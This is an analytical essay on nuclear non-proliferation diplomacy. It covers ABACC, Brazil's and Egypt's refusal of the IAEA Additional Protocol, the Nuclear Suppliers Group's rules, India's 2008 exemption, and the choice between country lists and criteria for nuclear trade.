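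ABACC is the only success, so nobody can prove which conditions it needed. Argentina and Brazil were roughly equal in technology, had settled their main dispute and both wanted foreign goods. In March 1991 they also founded a common market, Mercosur, with Paraguay and Uruguay. In the failed cases, one country had a nuclear-armed enemy whose weapons the agreement would leave in place, and its partner could not help against that threat. India had China, North Korea had the United States, and Iran has Israel and the United States. The clearest difference is that neither Argentina nor Brazil was in this position. Argentina had fought Britain, a nuclear power, over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Brazil supported Argentina diplomatically and represented its interests in London, so the war brought the neighbours closer.

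ABACC has at least survived the end of the friendship between presidents that helped create it. Javier Milei, who became Argentina's president in December 2023, had called Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a corrupt communist, but inspections continued as before. According to ABACC (2025), the agency trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA together on Brazil's enrichment plants in December 2025. Officials from both foreign ministries attended the liaison committee's meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

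In August 2025 Argentina and Brazil asked the United Nations General Assembly to make ABACC an observer, as Euratom, the European Union's nuclear agency, already was. The Assembly's legal committee dropped the request on 21 November after a proposal to take no action, according to the United Nations' *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials* (2025).

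## Why Brazil and Egypt refuse the Additional Protocol

Brazil lets Argentine and IAEA inspectors check the uranium in its plants, but gives them little power to look for uranium it has not declared. The IAEA gets that power from an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that a state adds to its ordinary safeguards agreement. About three-quarters of the world's states have one in force. Brazil and Egypt have refused the protocol since the IAEA introduced it in 1997. Brazil objects that the five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed, and Egypt objects that Israel has not joined the NPT.

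### What Iraq hid and what the Protocol adds

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered.

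The inspectors had done their job under ordinary safeguards, which was mostly to check a government's own declarations. The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and North Korea refused when the agency tried this in 1993.

The model Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research on enrichment that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or any building on a nuclear site at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, because enrichment leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, and they can ask to do this anywhere in the country. The state may cover commercially sensitive equipment during a visit, as long as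 the inspectors can answer their question another way.

The Protocol also allows the IAEA to draw a broader conclusion about a state. Under ordinary safeguards, the agency normally reports only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. With a Protocol in force, it can eventually report that the state has no undeclared material either. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working towards it for another 63.

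The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a Protocol in force in June 2025, and Guinea and Somalia have since brought the total to 146. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), a list of every state that has signed or is about to, does not include Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Venezuela, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the Protocol from January 2016 to February 2021, but never ratified it. Most of the other holdouts have little nuclear industry to inspect.

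### Brazil's condition

Brazil's refusal became policy on 18 December 2008, when President Lula signed the *National Strategy of Defense*. Under the strategy, Brazil would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions "without the nuclear powers having made any progress" towards their own disarmament. NTI points out that this ruled out the Protocol, which would have given the IAEA greater access, particularly to the navy's enrichment work.

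Brazil's condition in the strategy was progress toward disarmament, which is much less than disarmament itself. By 2009 the United States had cut its stockpile by more than 80 percent from its 1967 peak. In 2010 it agreed with Russia, in the New START treaty, to reduce the number of long-range warheads each had ready for use. On a literal reading, at least two of the nuclear powers had met the condition. Brazil could fairly answer that scrapping surplus Cold War warheads is not disarmament, especially while the same governments were spending heavily on new ones, but it has not said what would be enough.

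By 2015 Brazil's condition was even looser. The Government of Brazil (2015) told that year's NPT conference that any new verification duties "must be considered in the light of the Treaty's overall implementation". Nobody could say when the nuclear powers had met it. Brazil made a better argument in the same paper, that fear of proliferation should not be a "pretext" for new demands on states that have already given up nuclear weapons. New START expired in February 2026, so Brazil now has more reason to complain than it did in 2010.

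Brazilian diplomats were more practical in private. According to a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Brasilia (2009), Santiago Mourão, who ran the foreign ministry's disarmament division, repeated Brazil's public call for more balance between disarmament and non-proliferation when he met American diplomats in 2009. But he also expected Brazil to expand its enrichment and become a major supplier of nuclear fuel. Brazil did not plan to accept the Protocol, and would oppose making it universal unless there was an exception.

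An exception for Brazil would not have reduced any country's nuclear arsenal. The cable is an American summary and may have oversimplified what Mourão said, but it suggests the government was protecting its plants as well as a principle. De Jesus, in *O Brasil e a não-proliferação, o desarmamento e o uso pacífico*, finds both aims in Lula's policy between 2003 and 2010, when Brazil pressed the nuclear powers to disarm and tried to keep its freedom to develop nuclear technology.

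### The screens at Resende

Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, makes reactor fuel using centrifuges that the navy designed. In early 2004, while preparing to open the plant, Brazil put up panels that hid the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors. Brazilian officials said they were protecting trade secrets, above all the magnetic bearings on which the rotors spin.

Brazil's dispute with inspectors over its centrifuge plant concerned ordinary safeguards, which Brazil had accepted ten years earlier. Inspectors can measure the declared uranium that enters and leaves a centrifuge hall, but the accounts will still balance if the operator has added undeclared pipes to feed in and draw off more uranium. An operator can also reconnect the centrifuges to enrich uranium further than declared. To rule out both, inspectors need to see the pipes far more than the centrifuges.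 Under a compromise reached in late 2004, Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the piping and valves. The plant opened in 2006.

Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project estimated in *Science* in October 2004 that even the plant's first stage could make enough uranium for five or six bombs a year, if Brazil chose to use it that way. Some outsiders also wondered whether Brazil was hiding the origin of its centrifuge design, since plans had leaked from the European company Urenco to several countries. No proof has emerged that Brazil intended to make bombs or was hiding the design's origin. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, visited Brazil the same month and said he was sure it had no interest in nuclear weapons.

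Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate concern but a poor argument against the Protocol. Germany and the Netherlands, where Urenco has plants, have had it in force since 2004, and Japan, which also enriches uranium, since 1999. Urenco sells enrichment around the world and has at least as much to lose as Brazil, whose plant at Resende still cannot fuel both of the country's power reactors. However, the Protocol would extend inspectors' access beyond Resende to the workshops and laboratories where the navy builds and improves its centrifuges, and the secrets there are partly military.

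### A reactor that goes to sea

Brazil's navy began developing centrifuges to fuel a submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*. Williams (2026), in *Why Brazil Is Building Latin America's First Nuclear Submarine*, describes the vessel as a decades-long bet on sovereignty. According to Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, the submarine is now due in 2038, thirteen years late, and the navy wants another $194 million a year to finish it.

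The NPT forbids nuclear weapons but not nuclear submarines. Inspectors cannot board a warship on patrol, and no navy wants to show them its reactor. Most states' safeguards agreements therefore let them withdraw uranium from safeguards while they use it to fuel submarines. A government that wanted a bomb could divert this uranium and claim it was in a submarine.

Brazil's four-party agreement with Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA narrows the gap. It requires Brazil to arrange "special procedures" with the IAEA rather than simply lifting safeguards. The procedures apply only while the uranium is in use for propulsion, and Brazil must keep the agency informed of the amount and composition. Brazil opened talks on them in 2022. In June 2026 the European Union noted that the IAEA was still consulting the states that plan naval reactors.

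Australia is negotiating a similar arrangement for the nuclear submarines it is to get through a pact with the United States and Britain. It has had a Protocol in force since 1997 and has no enrichment plants, so the IAEA is well placed to rule out a hidden one. The evidence supporting Brazil's arrangement will be weaker because Brazil has enrichment plants and no Protocol. But Brazil has a grievance here too, because Australia's reactors will arrive containing weapons-grade uranium, while Brazil plans to use much less enriched fuel.

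Brazil has shown little sign of changing its position in 2025 or 2026. Lula defended peaceful uranium enrichment and spoke of national sovereignty when he visited the navy's nuclear centre at Aramar in August 2026, according to RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026). If the submarine is the main obstacle, Brazil could easily keep refusing for another decade.

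### Egypt, Israel and the 1995 resolution

Egypt's complaint is that Israel has never joined the NPT and keeps its reactor at Dimona outside safeguards. In a recent paper for the United Nations, the Government of Egypt called this a "dangerous imbalance". It has also argued that having every state join the treaty and accept full inspection would prevent "double standards", as Ahram Online's *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons* reports. Egypt itself signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, by which time it had largely given up hope that Israel would join first.

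Egypt secured its main diplomatic gain in 1995. The Arab states were reluctant to extend the NPT indefinitely while Israel remained outside it, so the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution on the Middle East, which the parties adopted along with the extension. It called on every state in the region to join the treaty, accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The resolution did not name Israel or set a deadline.

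Egypt regards the resolution as part of the deal for the extension, and believes that nobody has carried it out. The parties agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never met. The UN General Assembly then set up an annual conference, which first met in 2019, but Israel and the United States have stayed away. Egypt also raises the issue in Vienna, where the IAEA's members have adopted an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the region (Ahram Online, *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East*).

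The Additional Protocol is one of the few commitments Egypt can still withhold. Ahmed Aboul Gheit, foreign minister from 2004 to 2011, set out the policy in a speech that his deputy delivered. Egypt would not sign, "since it's a voluntary thing", and especially not while Israel remained outside the NPT, according to AP's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*. Egypt also signed the treaty for an African nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1996 but has still not ratified it, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project that tracks states' nuclear commitments. Egypt has not ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty either. Both treaties impose the same duties on all their members, so discrimination can't be Egypt's reason for not ratifying them.

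Israel's position does not force Egypt to refuse, either. Jordan, which also borders Israel, has had a Protocol in force since July 1998, and Kuwait, Iraq, Libya, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates later brought theirs into force. These states share Egypt's complaint. All of them belong to the Non-Aligned Movement (2021), which told the IAEA that universal safeguards in the Middle East were a necessary step towards a nuclear-free zone. But Egypt proposed the zone in 1974 and has led the campaign ever since, so it would lose more face than Jordan if it gave up its leverage and got nothing in return.

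Refusing the Protocol has done Egypt very little harm so far. In 2017 it signed contracts with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, for four large reactors at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast, financed mostly by a $25 billion Russian loan. Construction of the first began in July 2022 and of the fourth in January 2024. Russia did not insist on the Protocol and did not need to, because the suppliers' rules for reactors require only ordinary safeguards on everything nuclear in the buyer's country, which Egypt already had.

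Egypt's record has one flaw. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare uranium and some small experiments with it, many of them decades old. Egypt said it had misunderstood its duties. It cooperated with the investigation, which found no weapons programme. The amounts were tiny, but a Protocol would help inspectors find this kind of undeclared work.

### Who carries the burden

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) records that all five nuclear-weapon states have Protocols in force, but that these are voluntary and differ from the Model Additional Protocol. The American one is the closest to the model, although it lets the United States exclude any site or information on national security grounds. China's and Russia's mainly cover their nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors in any of the five states are likely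 to find, at most, evidence of exports to another country's bomb programme.

Brazil is right that the burden is unequal, but it is less clear that this explains its refusal, since most developing states have accepted the Protocol on the same terms. Albania, Cuba and Tanzania, three of the four countries that voted against the NPT in 1968, now have Protocols in force. Indonesia, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, signed its Protocol in September 1999 and brought it into force the same day.

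This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Protocol places almost no burden on a country with no nuclear industry. Tanzania, for example, has no centrifuge workshops to inspect. Brazil is one of the few non-nuclear-weapon states that enrich uranium. Of these, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept the Protocol, while Argentina, Brazil and Iran do not. The three that accept it are all American allies with a nuclear power committed to their defence, so they arguably have less reason to mind the treaty's inequality.

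South Africa is a better comparison. It has no such ally, it once had nuclear weapons, and it has often criticised the nuclear powers for failing to disarm. It also mines uranium and has insisted on its right to enrich it. Yet it signed the Protocol on 13 September 2002 and brought it into force the same day. South Africa had strong reasons to prove that its weapons programme was over, and by then it had no working enrichment plant or naval reactor to protect. Brazil has both, which probably explains more of the difference than any disagreement about fairness.

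### Making the Protocol a condition of sale

The Protocol is voluntary, as Egypt often points out, and the IAEA's members have repeatedly described adopting it as each state's sovereign decision. The European Union nevertheless calls it part of "the current verification standard" under the NPT. Some suppliers have tried to make it a requirement in practice by refusing to sell to states without one.

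In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that, from the following year, only states that had signed the Protocol should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. He also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Enrichment can produce material for a bomb, as can reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. This second proposal had the same flaw as the NPT's 1967 date, because it would have fixed the list of holders as it stood that year.

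The NSG decides by consensus and Brazil is a member, so it could block either proposal. In June 2011, after seven years of argument, the group's 46 members agreed on conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The buyer must belong to the NPT, be in good standing with the IAEA, and promise not to use the technology for explosives. It must also have a Protocol in force or, "pending this", apply safeguards that include a regional system of accounting and control.

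The exception was plainly written with ABACC in mind, although the guidelines do not name it, because Euratom is the only comparable system and all of its members already have the Protocol. The words "pending this" suggest that Argentina and Brazil will eventually sign, but the rule sets no date. Brazil had obtained roughly the exception that Mourão described in 2009.

Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, calls the result a compromise between states that wanted to stop the technology spreading and states that feared discrimination by the countries that already process nearly all the world's fuel commercially. That fear was reasonable, because every country that has developed enrichment for power reactors belongs to the NSG, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2018, so a newcomer must buy from the group that sets the conditions. Egypt has neither an Additional Protocol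 nor a regional safeguards system, so an NSG member that follows the rule cannot sell it enrichment technology, although Egypt can still buy reactors and fuel.

The United States pushed hardest for the Protocol condition in the 2011 rule, but it may soon break it. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia does not require a Protocol. The agreement strengthens inspection only at sites where the two countries work together, according to the Arms Control Association, which urged the Senate in November 2026 to reject the deal. The IAEA would get no assured access to undeclared sites or to centrifuge research that uses no uranium. The agreement also provides for a two-year study that could lead to an American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. The United States has not broken the rule yet, because only the transfer of enrichment technology would conflict with it.

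Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the inspection terms of the planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory" on 18 November (Murphy, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, 2026). The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington expects the agreement to take effect this month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). In 2020 President Trump told the IAEA that all countries should adopt the Protocol. His administration will now find it hard to urge Egypt or Brazil to do so.

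### Principle, bargaining or concealment

A government could complain of discrimination because it objects on principle, is holding out for a better offer or has something to hide. Governments with these different motives should behave differently when circumstances change.

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The government names a benchmark and signs when others meet it, or refuses even when this costs it a valuable sale | It settles for an exemption that leaves the inequality in place |
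| Bargaining | It signs in return for a concession | It turns down a generous offer |
| Concealment | Its objections centre on particular sites, or samples reveal undeclared work | It opens those sites to inspectors without being obliged to |

Brazil fails part of the test for principle, because it never set a benchmark and was satisfied with an exemption in 2011. In its favour, it ratified the test-ban treaty in 1998, which also binds the nuclear powers, so it seems to object more to unequal duties than to duties in general. Brazil openly said at Resende that it was concealing technology, but there is no good evidence that it is concealing a weapons programme. Its constitution forbids one, and Argentine inspectors would have a strong interest in reporting any sign of one.

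The IAEA could test why Brazil refuses the Protocol by offering a version that excludes its naval sites, much as the American one excludes military sites. If Brazil accepted, that would show the submarine was the obstacle, whereas another refusal would make its disarmament argument more credible. The IAEA is unlikely to make this offer because it most wants to see the naval sites, and other states would ask for the same terms.

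Egypt's conduct looks most like bargaining, though over a matter of principle. It has held to one clearly stated condition for decades and has stayed out of several treaties for the same reason. But Egypt has lost nothing by refusing the Protocol, so its refusal is weak evidence of how strongly it holds its position. If Russia had made the Protocol a condition of the El Dabaa contract, Egypt would have had to choose between its reactors and its stand on Israel. Since the Saudi agreement, Egypt can ask any future supplier for terms at least as lenient as Saudi Arabia's.

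## India's exemption from nuclear trade rules, and the choice between naming countries and setting criteria

India, a favoured American partner, has already had easier nuclear terms than other buyers, as Saudi Arabia would under its planned agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, exempted India on 6 September 2008 from its main condition of sale, which requires safeguards on all nuclear activities in the buyer's country. India had not joined the NPT and was keeping its nuclear weapons.

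### What India offered

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, issued a joint statement in Washington. Bush agreed that India, as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", should have the same benefits as other such states. This wording treated India almost as a nuclear-weapon state without calling it one. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to ask the other nuclear suppliers to change their rules.

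The Bush administration wanted a strong India to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. India wanted recognition, but it also badly needed uranium. Its mines could not supply enough for its power reactors, which ran at about half their capacity in 2008.

In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA safeguards. In its 2006 separation plan, it offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors in operation or under construction under safeguards by 2014. By the government's figures, this would raise the safeguarded share of reactor capacity from 19 percent to 65 percent. The other eight reactors stayed outside safeguards, along with the military plants and the fast breeder programme, which could produce a lot of plutonium. India would also decide for itself whether any reactor it built later was civilian.

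India's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets it choose which plants to place under safeguards, much as the five nuclear powers do. IAEA (2008) describes the draft as an "umbrella agreement" that covers whatever facilities India notifies to the agency. The agreement came into force on 11 May 2009 (IAEA, *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2009). India's terms are stricter than those of the five powers because it may not freely remove a plant from the list.

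Many Indians thought their government was giving away too much. The communist parties withdrew their support over the deal in July 2008, and Manmohan Singh then survived a confidence vote by 275 votes to 256.

### Three days in Vienna

Any one of the NSG's 45 members could have blocked the exemption. A first meeting in August ended without agreement. Six smaller members (Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland) wanted tougher conditions, especially on nuclear tests.

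The group met again on 4 September. Pacific Forum (2019) recounts that the second day's talks broke up at 2.30 in the morning. The main open question was whether the text should state that all cooperation would end automatically if India tested a weapon. By then Switzerland and New Zealand had accepted a revised draft, but Austria and Ireland were holding out, reportedly with China's encouragement.

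India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had tried to reassure the doubters that day. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) restated India's commitment to the "non-discriminatory and total elimination of nuclear weapons", and India repeated that it would continue its voluntary halt to testing. John Rood, the chief American negotiator, thought the statement had given the talks momentum, but American pressure probably mattered more. WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, accused the United States of using "strong-arm" methods on the six governments. Austria and Ireland gave way on 6 September.

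The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allows members to sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for peaceful use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. Members must still show restraint over enrichment and reprocessing technology, and must tell each other at every annual meeting which sales they have approved. The exemption has no expiry date and rests on commitments by India that left it a good deal of freedom.

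| What India gave | What India kept |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the plants it declared civilian | Eight power reactors and all its military plants outside safeguards |
| An Additional Protocol for its civilian plants | No inspection of the rest |
| A voluntary halt to nuclear tests | The legal right to test |
| Support for a future treaty to end production of bomb material | Freedom to go on producing it in the meantime |
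| No sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | Its own enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| Export controls that match the NSG's | No vote on the NSG's rules |

India was already doing some of the items in the left-hand column. It had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998 and had no record of selling enrichment technology. The main new concessions were the extra inspections and the promise to follow the NSG's export rules.

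Austria and Ireland did not get the clause on testing they wanted. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported that the final text does not directly mention future Indian tests. If India tested, any member could call for consultations, and the group would then have to agree on what to do. Some individual suppliers went further. While Congress was debating the deal in 2006, Senator Barack Obama stated on the record that American sales of fuel and reactors would end if India tested. Japan included a similar condition in its agreement with India in 2016.

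### Did the exemption reward defiance?

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008), issued the same day, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics saw it as unfair to the states that had obeyed the rules. South Africa had given up its bombs before it could buy nuclear goods freely, while India, which had refused the treaty for forty years, could now buy the same goods and keep its weapons. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued in *NSG Membership* (2011) that the exemption undermined the credibility of the whole regime.

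The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's claim that the exemption violated the NPT is doubtful, because the treaty only requires safeguards on the material involved in a sale, and the exemption preserves those. Critics had a better case under the decisions of the 1995 NPT conference, which asked new buyers to meet the suppliers' safeguards condition and to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, neither of which India did.

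Supporters replied that inspectors could now enter plants that had been closed to them. The IAEA's *Addition to the List of Facilities Subject to Safeguards Under the Agreement* (2020) shows that India had listed all 14 promised reactors by December 2014. By December 2019 the list had grown to 28 facilities, including 20 reactors, some still under construction.

The deal accounts for only some of the 20 reactors listed for safeguards. Six, two each at Tarapur, Rajasthan and Kudankulam, already came under older agreements that India had made with the IAEA when it bought foreign reactors. Another two at Kudankulam are Russian, and Russia would have had to require safeguards on them anyway. India built the other 12, which inspectors would probably not have seen without the deal. The IAEA has since published two more additions to the list, in August 2020 and January 2023.

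These inspections also achieve less in India than they would in a country without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil, where they can show that nobody is making a bomb. In India they show only that certain reactors are not contributing to an arsenal that other plants supply. The Arms Control Association worried mainly that imported fuel would make it easier to supply that arsenal, because India could burn foreign uranium in its power stations and save its own for weapons.

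The growth of India's and Pakistan's arsenals does not clearly support that fear, though it was reasonable. SIPRI estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in January 2025. Over the same period Pakistan, which had no exemption, went from about 60 to about 170. Pakistan's growth may partly have been a reaction to the deal, as the association believes. But if Pakistan could expand this fast without imported fuel for the purpose, a shortage of uranium was probably not what limited India's arsenal.

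No state has left the NPT since the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in 2008. The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists Brazil and Argentina, which had accepted full safeguards in the 1990s, among its members, so both joined the consensus for India. They may have thought the exemption fair, or they may not have wanted to quarrel with Washington over it.

India has gained less from the exemption than either side expected. It bought enough uranium to run its reactors properly, but the only foreign reactors it has built since 2008 are Russian. A 2010 Indian law deterred American companies by exposing suppliers to claims after an accident. The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026) reports that the government now intends to admit private and foreign investors. The exemption also permitted sales without requiring them. Australia signed a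 nuclear agreement with India in 2014 but agreed to sell it uranium only in July 2026, according to Dutta's *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (2026), which attributes exporters' caution to India's absence from the NPT.

### India and Pakistan ask to join

The exemption let India take part in nuclear trade but gave it no vote on the suppliers' guidelines. The suppliers only had to consult India about changes. In 2011 they made NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, which excluded India because it is not a member.

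President Obama had backed India's membership in the NSG in 2010, and India applied in May 2016, shortly before it entered the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Pakistan applied about a week later. IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership* reports that Pakistan told the IAEA on 18 May that it would follow the NSG's guidelines and applied the next day. Both applicants had nuclear weapons and neither belonged to the NPT. The NSG's chairman, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi (now head of the IAEA), wanted a special meeting on this problem before the group took up the applications.

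Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June 2016 but agreed only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported. China was the most outspoken opponent. Wang Qun, its chief arms control official, insisted that applicants must have signed the NPT. "This is a pillar, not something that China set," he said, according to ARY News' *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*.

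The Nuclear Suppliers Group treats membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a factor in admitting countries, not as a strict requirement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the factors that members "should" consider, which include belonging to the NPT, one of several regional treaties against nuclear weapons, or an equivalent agreement. Brazil entered the group before it joined the NPT, and *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Parekh, 2026) cites France as a similar precedent.

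Neither precedent helps India much. Brazil already belonged to a regional treaty and had full safeguards, and France was one of the five nuclear-weapon states. Parekh suggests that India's membership of the MTCR could count as an equivalent agreement, but the MTCR is an export arrangement that doesn't require its members to give up nuclear weapons. India would have needed the NSG members to overlook the factor, which they were free to do.

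By November 2016 China was instead asking for a formula that was "non-discriminatory and applicable to all non-NPT states", according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016). In 2017 it described this as a "two-step" approach, in which the group would first agree on a general rule and then consider individual applicants (the full statement is in Business Standard's *China's position on India's NSG entry remains 'unchanged'*). This was hard to reconcile with Wang's position in Seoul, since a group that requires NPT membership would not need a rule for states outside the treaty.

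In practice, both positions kept India out unless Pakistan could also get in. China had publicly supported Pakistan's efforts to work with the NSG before either country applied. It has also continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which has no exemption, and it defended the earlier sales by saying it had promised them before it joined the group in 2004. Making its own exception for Pakistan makes China's support for general rules less convincing.

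But the argument for a general rule does not depend on China's motives. Goldschmidt made it in 2011, and Hibbs (2016) made it again in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, three months before India applied.

### Applying the Grossi draft to three states

After the Seoul meeting, Grossi stayed on to look for a formula on behalf of the new South Korean chairman. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a two-page draft of nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* (2016) printed all nine. The table shows whether the three nuclear-armed states that had never signed the treaty met each commitment that month. Israel, one of the three, had not applied for membership.

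| Commitment | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian from other nuclear plants | Yes | No formal plan | No |
| Declare all civilian plants to the IAEA | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards on every declared civilian plant | Yes | Largely, under separate agreements for each power reactor | Only a small research reactor at Soreq |
| Additional Protocol for those plants | Yes, since 2014 | No | No |
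| No use of imports in uninspected plants | Yes | Could promise | Could promise |
| No nuclear tests | Voluntary halt | Voluntary halt | Signed the test-ban treaty |
| Describe its plans to support the test-ban treaty | Could do so | Could do so | Signed, but has not ratified |
| Work towards eliminating nuclear weapons | Stated policy | Stated policy | Has never admitted having any |
| Not block other applicants outside the NPT | Could promise | Could promise | Could promise |

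India passes if its voluntary halt to testing counts as a commitment not to test. It could have met the remaining conditions by writing a letter. Pakistan fails the conditions on the separation plan, the declaration and the Protocol. It could have met all three in a few years without giving up any warheads, because its power reactors were already under safeguards and the Protocol would have applied only to civilian plants.

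Israel fails for a different reason. Separating its civilian plants from its military ones would require it to acknowledge that the military ones exist, which it has refused to do since the 1960s.

The Arms Control Association complained that the draft set "an extremely low bar" and required nothing of India that it had not already promised in 2008. The association also pointed out that membership would not bring an exemption from the safeguards condition, so Pakistan could meet all nine commitments, join the group and still be unable to buy a reactor from most of the other members. The promise not to block later applicants was meant to protect Pakistan if India joined first, but it would only have required India to join a consensus of all the other members, any of which could still have blocked Pakistan.

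In Pakistan's view, the process favoured India from the start. A commentary in South Asian Voices describes Pakistan as "equally-credentialed" and calls for transparent criteria. That description is generous to Pakistan, because its leading centrifuge scientist, A.Q. Khan, had run a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, while India has no comparable history.

None of Grossi's nine commitments concerns an applicant's past exports, although that criterion would have best separated the two applicants, so he was probably not trying only to fit the rule to India. Parekh, writing for a New Delhi defence institute, wants a criterion on past exports added and NPT membership removed as a consideration.

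Several members proposed instead that a country must have signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, as every NSG member had. This would have reversed the result, because India and Pakistan would have failed the test and Israel would have passed. In 2007, while the suppliers were discussing India, Israel had circulated its own proposed criteria for trade with states outside the NPT, and they fitted its record fairly well.

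The members never adopted Grossi's draft, and ten years after applying, neither India nor Pakistan has joined. Parekh lists Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland alongside China among the members that have raised difficulties over India's bid. India is still collecting endorsements, most recently in June 2026 from Slovakia, which promised only a "constructive approach", according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The 2008 exemption, which names only India, is still in force, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told NPT members in New York in May 2026 that it aimed at a "common, non-discriminatory standard" for sales.

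### Country lists and criteria compared

A country-list rule names the states that are allowed or refused a technology, while a criteria-based rule gives access to any state that meets its conditions. The 2008 exemption is a country-list rule that names only India, and China was asking for a criteria-based one. Many rules combine the two approaches, as the American tiers for AI chips did in 2025.

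Under Grossi's draft, a state that met all nine commitments would still have needed the consent of every member to join. People called the draft a criteria-based rule, but strictly speaking it was not one, because meeting the criteria gave a state no right to join. A government deciding whether to pay for inspections or change its laws needs to know whether meeting the commitments would entitle it to membership.

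A country list makes each state's current position clear. Indian power companies, for example, have known since 2008 that they may import fuel. But an excluded state cannot predict from a list when its position will change, since that depends on other governments' politics. Criteria are more predictable if they are matters of fact, such as whether a state has an Additional Protocol in force. A criterion such as working towards "the total elimination of nuclear weapons" is less predictable because members could argue indefinitely about whether a state meets it.

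Favouritism is visible when the rules name countries, and it was clear in 2008 that the United States was doing India a favour. Criteria move favouritism into the drafting, where outsiders find it harder to see, and into the decision about who meets them. An independent body could make that decision, but in the NSG the applicant's friends and rivals make it.

The best argument for criteria is usually that they give countries an incentive to improve. Pakistan pledged to follow the NSG's guidelines the day before it applied for membership, presumably because it thought this would help its case. It still has no Additional Protocol, and no NSG rule would reward it for adopting one. China's willingness to sell it reactors anyway also weakens the incentive.

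But India made real concessions to get onto a list, a chance that a smaller country would not have had. India had bargaining power, including its large market and Washington's interest in it as a partner.

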